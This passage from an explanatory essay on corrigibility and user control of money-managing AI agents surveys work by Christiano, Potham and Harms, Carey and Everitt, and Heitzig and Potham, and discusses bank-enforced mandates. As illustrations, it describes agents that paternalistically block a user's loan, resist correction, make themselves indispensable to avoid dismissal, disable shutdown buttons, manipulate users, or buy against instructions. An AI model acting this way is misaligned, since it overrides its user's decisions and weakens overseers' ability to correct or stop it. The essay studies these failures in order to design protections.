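The premise is plausible, and even Arneson accepts it. He calls autonomy a key component of a good life, but still thinks that a coercive shove can sometimes improve that life. The conclusion therefore depends on how much autonomy counts. Suppose the agent expects blocking the loan to be worth 20,000 to Ana before it accounts for her autonomy. If it values her making this decision at 15,000, it still blocks the loan, but at 25,000 it sends the money. If she wanted to lend twice as much and the expected gain from blocking doubled to 40,000, the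 agent would block the loan even at 25,000. A large enough expected gain will outweigh any fixed value placed on autonomy, and the agent itself estimates that gain.

Giving autonomy a very large weight may not help either, if the agent tries to maximise Ana's autonomy over her life. Dworkin notes that restricting someone's autonomy now can increase it later, which is one argument for banning drugs that destroy the mind. The agent could reason that losing 40,000 would deprive Ana of three important choices in retirement, while blocking the loan deprives her of only one today. Doubling the weight on autonomy doubles both sides of the comparison, so the agent would still block the loan.

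Autonomy protects Ana more reliably as a limit on what the agent may do. An agent bound by that limit would not take the decision from her, even to give her more money or more choices later. Feinberg's sovereignty is a limit of this kind. London and Heidari's condition is also a limit, but it protects the options she values rather than the act of choosing. An agent that could secure everything she wanted without consulting her would meet the condition, unless deciding for herself was one of her goals.

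A limit is open to Arneson's charge of fanaticism. Soft paternalism and advance requests cover many of the worst cases, including scams, confusion and dementia. But suppose Ana is competent and well informed, has no other income and wants to give away all 100,000. An absolute limit would require the agent to help her, even though the gift would ruin her.

The limit could instead have an exception for extreme harm. But if the agent decides what counts as extreme, an agent that overestimates harm will cross the limit when it shouldn't. It would be safer for Ana to set the exception herself. She could, for instance, ask the agent to wait a month before sending any transfer that would leave her with less than 20,000. The loan to her brother would leave her with 60,000, so the agent would have to send it.

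## Which objectives and rules leave the user in control?

Suppose Ana has told her agent to wait a month before sending any transfer that would leave her with less than 20,000. The rule protects her only if the agent waits even when it disagrees, and sends the money when the month is over. Some researchers try to ensure this by giving agents an objective that leaves them no reason to take control. Other proposals put the limits outside the agent, for instance at the bank, where they work whatever the agent's objective is.

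### Following short-term preferences

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) proposes an *act-based* agent, which does what its user would want it to do now, even if it expects something else to be better for her in the long run. Users' short-term preferences include some about control. People want a machine to stop when they press its off button and don't want it to lie to them. An act-based agent stops because its user wants it to, so, unlike the agent in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be unsure of her interests to defer to her.

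One version of this agent predicts how happy the user would be with each action it might take. If Ana's agent considered locking up her savings so that she couldn't lend them to her brother, it could predict that she would object while knowing very little about her. Christiano argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easy compared with devising the deception. The prediction is harder if the agent considered moving her savings to earn more interest. Ana might approve of the higher rate, but the agent would misjudge her reaction if it left out the notice period for withdrawals.

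Christiano warns against deference that is only a means to an end. An agent might share its user's long-term values and defer to her because deferring usually serves those values, but he thinks a slight difference in values would "totally break" its corrigibility. Suppose Ana expects to lose 20,000 on the loan and values the chance to help her brother at 22,000, while her agent values it at 18,000. Even if they agree about everything else in her finances, Ana wants to make the loan and the agent wants to stop it. The agent also has a reason to keep her from correcting its estimate, because with the right figure it would send the money.

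An act-based agent with the same wrong estimate could still predict that Ana would prefer it to have the right one. Christiano therefore expects corrigible agents to become more corrigible over time, and compares the range of acceptable starting points to a broad basin. He admits this is a simplification, because some small changes to a mind would take it outside that range.

The proposal also depends on what counts as a preference. If the agent goes by what Ana would want after long reflection, it can refuse the loan and claim that a wiser Ana would agree. If it goes by what she says now, it can't do that, but it will also carry out orders she later regrets.

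### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose giving an AI model the single goal of empowering its principal to guide, correct and control it. Any other good behaviour, such as honesty towards strangers, would come from the principal's instructions. The model would protect itself only to remain available to the principal, and would shut down when told to. It would acquire resources "only as directed by and for the principal". The who-benefits test checks whether acquisitions are *for* the principal, but not whether the principal directed them.

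An appendix gives dozens of short cases with verdicts to show a model what corrigible behaviour looks like. Several resemble things Ana's agent did or might do.

| What the agent does | Verdict | Similar act by Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the principal's favourite food without asking | Not corrigible | Moves 12,000 into a reserve |
| Closes a fridge door that someone left open, and says so | Corrigible | Cancels a duplicate payment, and says so |
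| Looks for more computing power because the principal wants a video game | Not corrigible | Gathers access that it might need later |
| Gives edible food to a food bank after an order to throw it away | Not corrigible | Lends her brother less than she asked |
| Does research that could make the principal rich, and says so | Corrigible | Drafts a plan for cutting her bills |

The grocery trip would pass the who-benefits test because the principal gets the food. Potham and Harms would let the agent suggest the trip but not make it. The principal didn't request the research either, but it has little effect on the world until the principal decides to use it.

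The case closest to Ana's loan concerns a principal who gets drunk on Friday nights. The agent expects him to ignore its advice. It could secretly give him a drug that removes the desire to drink, and it predicts he would later approve. He would also be better able to correct the agent if he were sober. Even so, the agent only advises him and accepts his refusal, partly because drugging him might shift power from him to the agent.

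The agent's rejection of the drug is reassuring, but it doesn't clearly follow from the stated goal. The drug would make the principal more capable, which counts in its favour, and the agent rejects it out of a general caution about manipulation and unforeseen effects. A more confident agent might decide differently. The cases also suggest that corrigibility could be tiresome. In one, the agent keeps following the principal around so that he can notice its flaws, and backs off only when he tells it to. Potham and Harms describe a research programme for training and testing such models but report no results.

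### Stopping an agent without a loss

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a narrower property, *shutdown instructability*, about which they can prove theorems. It concerns only the order to shut down, and it has three parts:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the person tells it to, even in situations where she would not in fact have given the order.
- *Vigilance*: the person gives the order whenever, on the information she has, she would be better off if the agent stopped. The agent must make sure that she does, which will usually mean keeping her informed.
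- *Caution*: on average, shutting the agent down would leave her no worse off than a neutral baseline.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties leaves the person at or above the baseline on average. Whenever stopping would be better for her, she tells the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good for her as stopping, and caution guarantees that stopping would not put her below the baseline on average.

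Without a requirement of caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Ana's agent did this by moving her savings into loans that only it could manage well. If the baseline is the 104,000 she would have had in her old account, dismissing the agent leaves her 7,000 short of that baseline. The agent therefore fails on caution, even if it would leave promptly when dismissed. Ana would still count as vigilant if she kept it, because dismissing it would make her worse off.

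The definitions also distinguish a paternalistic agent from a corrigible one. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever stopping is better for the person, whether or not she asks. A disobedient agent can meet this definition. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she requests, but it has worked out what she values and still ends the conversation whenever that is better for her.

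The difference matters if the user changes her mind. An agent is *non-obstructive* if she would do at least as well with it as with it switched off, even if her values changed, and her orders with them. The manipulative chatbot fails this test because a user who came to care only about whether it obeyed her would get −1 from the chatbot and 0 from switching it off. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive under all changes that leave the user vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. An agent that had learned what Ana wanted last year might serve her well until she began to care more about her brother.

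Non-obstruction does not require caution, so an indispensable agent can satisfy it. Shutdown instructability would still allow Ana's agent to refuse to send the 40,000, as long as she could dismiss it without loss and send the money herself. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that it permits some manipulation. For example, an agent that cures cancer would be allowed to manipulate someone into giving it more computing power, because she would still be better off letting it continue.

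Vigilance and caution are also hard to build into an agent, because both depend on what is truly good for the person. If designers could specify that, they could tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as penalising large or irreversible effects, or having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan. Caution may be easier to check when savings are involved, since a bank can say what it would cost to close an account.

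### Rewarding the user's power

Other researchers would reward an agent directly for how much its user can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the goals she could attain. The agent doesn't try to learn which goals she actually has. For every goal she *might* have, it estimates C, the probability that she would attain it if she tried, reduced for any delay. Her power, in bits, is

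I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that a few reliable options score higher than many unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Ignoring delays, suppose Ana could keep her savings, lend them to her brother, buy a car or give to charity.

| Ana's position | C for the four goals | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out any order | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
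| The agent blocks only the loan | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| The agent carries out half her orders, at random | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
| The agent locks up all her savings | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

By this measure, blocking the loan reduces Ana's power even if the loan is a bad idea. Unlike the empowerment measure that Yang and colleagues used to study bystanders, this one concerns goals, and it also allows for human error. If Ana is eight times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option, the best menu for her has seven options, because with more she would choose the wrong one too often.

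An agent that allows for error in the user's orders also has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose Ana gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, makes mistakes equally often when asked to confirm an order, and loses 1 percent of the value of her goal with each step of delay. If the agent acts on her first order, C is 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises C to 0.964, but asking for a second lowers it to 0.958, so the agent should ask once and then obey.

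In this example, Ana's agent has to commit in advance to obeying once she has confirmed. Heitzig and Potham point out that delaying an irreversible action leaves the person free to choose for longer, so without the commitment the agent could keep finding reasons to wait. Their objective encourages such commitments because people can plan better when they know how the agent will react. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an earlier version of the measure that gives even more weight to promises. That version assumes that people prepare for the worst action the agent has not ruled out.

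### When more power means less control

The agent's full objective combines everyone's power over time. If the objective's adjustable parameters are set to 1 and the future gets full weight, the agent tries to minimise the average of 2^(−I), added up over people and periods, where I is a person's power in bits. This protects people with little power, including bystanders. If Ana and a stranger have one bit each, no gain to Ana can make up for the loss of the stranger's only bit.

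But an agent that protects Ana's future power may have a reason to restrict her now. Heitzig and Potham expect such an agent to give people the means to harm themselves only if it believes they probably won't. Suppose Ana has 5 bits of power a year with access to her savings and 4 with them locked away. If she has access and makes the loan, she drops to 2 bits in the second year. Counting only Ana and only two years, the agent does better by locking the savings away if it thinks the chance of the loan is above 2/7, or about 29 percent.

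The agent could do this without any view about whether the loan is wise. Spending money uses up options, so the agent would object to an expensive wedding for the same reason. Heitzig and Potham mention another design, in which the agent helps its principal with her actual goals but may not reduce people's total power in the long run. That would be a limit instead of a quantity to maximise, but it would protect total power, not Ana's right to decide, and could still rule out the wedding.

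Heitzig and Potham also examine whether the agent would disable the buttons that let a person pause or destroy it. In their model, it disables the destroy button for most parameter values, because destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless the person is likely to use it too often or would lose too much power while the agent is paused.

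That second exception is troubling because an agent that made Ana more dependent on it would be less willing to let her pause it. In the paper's approximation for a patient agent, if Ana would lose d bits of power during a pause, the agent leaves the pause button on only if the chance that she will press it at any step is below about 1/d. When d is 10, the agent puts about a thousand times as many goals within her reach as she would have during a pause, and the limit is about 10 percent.

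The true limit may be much stricter, because the paper's appendix appears to use a different formula from its main text. The appendix raises the number of bits to a negative power, while the objective in the main text raises 2 to *minus* the number of bits. With the main text's formula and the parameters set to 1, the limit is roughly 1/(2^d − 1), where d is the number of bits. For 10 bits, that is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10.

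The agent may also gain more power than the person it helps. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if the human gains power too. It could become a problem for Ana if the agent learned to predict her suppliers' prices in a way she couldn't follow. She would get better deals, but she would be less and less able to check its decisions.

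To reduce dependence on the agent, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it plan as if it might break down at any step. Suppose the loan arrangement gives Ana 7 bits of power while the agent works but 4 if it fails, and an ordinary account gives her 6 either way. An agent with the parameters set to 1 would choose the ordinary account if it assumed a chance of failure above 1 in 7. Designers could set the assumed failure rate higher than they expect, so that the agent leaves her able to manage without it.

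Designers could also make the agent assume that it might become corrupted and start *minimising* human power. That should give it some reason to keep the destroy button working, although the paper doesn't analyse that combination. These results all come from theory and toy models, and an agent managing real savings would need a reliable model of how people pursue their goals.

### Limits that the agent can't change

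A spending limit doesn't have to depend on the agent's objective, because someone other than the agent can enforce it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent has valid access to the person's account. Only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy.

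Luitel's remedy is a signed record of what the user has authorised for a particular task, often called a *mandate*. The provider turns the user's request into specific limits, the user approves them, and the shop checks the purchase against them before accepting it. A reference number links the records of the provider, the shop and the payment service. If the agent passes the job to another agent, the same limits apply. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides part of this, including a record of the approved limits. It doesn't settle who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

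A mandate for paying Ana's bills might contain three terms, which her bank would enforce.

| Term | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Payments only to her existing suppliers, up to 2,500 a month | Moving her savings into a notice account or into loans |
| No changes to passwords or recovery addresses | Locking her out |
| Authority ends after three months unless she renews it | Keeping access that she has forgotten about |

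The agent could spend at most 7,500 before its authority expired, instead of all 100,000. The terms would stop a thief and a paternalistic agent equally well, so the bank wouldn't have to judge which it was dealing with. But a mandate only restricts what an agent may do. It can't make the agent send 40,000 to Ana's brother, so Ana also needs her own access to the money.

If Ana does nothing, an agent with a three-month mandate loses its access when the mandate expires, while one with permanent access keeps it. Losing access could cause trouble if she were in hospital on the renewal date, so the bank should keep paying her regular bills after the agent's authority ends. Expiry is also less useful if she renews without thinking, much as users of Anthropic's programming agent approved most of its requests.

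Portable records make it easier to let a mandate lapse. Ana's agent could list her contracts, their end dates and any discounts in a format that she and a rival service can read. It could store the list somewhere she can reach without the agent. In the earlier lock-in example, changing agents would cost her 300. If the list cut that to 100, the provider's service could decline only a third as far before switching became worthwhile for her.

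The law is only beginning to address these limits. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Luitel, it defines a "custodial user agent" as one whose authority is transparent, documented, limited and revocable, and generally requires such agents to record their actions in real time. It doesn't expressly require evidence that links one company's records to another's. The US standards agency, NIST, is working on identity and permissions for agents, but its initial plan covers agents inside organisations and leaves consumers' agents for later.

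### Objections to full corrigibility

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) offers a method for making almost any goal corrigible without losing performance, which would answer the objection that an agent that accepts correction will be worse at its job. The method scores each action by the reward the agent would expect if it could refuse all updates without penalty. The agent pursues only the immediate score, so it gains nothing by actually resisting an update. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and changes to their goals.

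The language models received their new goal through a prompt. Liu's checklist of fiduciary duties was also given in a prompt, and it made no significant difference to how faithfully a model negotiated. So although the coding result is encouraging, it is weak evidence about an agent that handles someone's money for years.

Another worry is that corrigibility might not last as systems become more capable. Christiano discusses an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle later and behave in extreme ways. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it could reinterpret. But he concedes that if a system has to learn corrigibility, what it learns may fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility can't be the only protection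 against such failures.

A fully corrigible agent will also carry out harmful orders. In Potham and Harms' cases, it photographs strangers without their consent and kills a burglar after warning its principal and suggesting an alternative. Potham and Harms propose vetting principals, holding them legally responsible and adding technical limits that no principal can override. These measures would help, but by proposing them, they in effect concede that corrigibility alone is not enough. An agent for the general public would need such limits from the start, because a provider can't vet millions of users as it might vet a few operators of a powerful system.

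The provider could instead be the principal and instruct the agent to help its users within limits. That would prevent many harmful orders, but Ana would have only as much control as the provider gave her. Potham and Harms want such an agent to put its principal's new orders above earlier ones. If the provider told it to stop releasing large sums, a perfectly corrigible agent would refuse Ana's requests to do so. Mandates enforced by her bank would limit what the provider could do with her money, but the provider would still be the agent's principal.

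Obeying a user who is wrong can also leave them worse off. An agent that really did understand Ana better than she understands herself could do more for her by overruling her, and people who insisted on making their own decisions might fall behind those who let capable agents decide. With her investments, where she mainly cares about the return, Ana can get good results and keep control by telling the agent to invest well and keep the money available to her. But with the loan, the agent can't both follow her decision and prevent what it regards as her mistake.

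Full corrigibility can also make promises less credible. A reader of Christiano's essay asked how AI systems could trust one another's commitments if their users could always override them. One answer in the discussion was to separate binding agreements from delegation. The person would first make a commitment by other means, then let a corrigible agent carry it out.

The same answer would help Ana hold herself to a decision. If she asked a fully corrigible agent to block any loans to her brother for six months, she could cancel the request the next day. She could instead put some of her savings in an account that requires six months' notice for withdrawals. The restriction would then be her own decision, the bank would enforce it, and the agent could not extend it.
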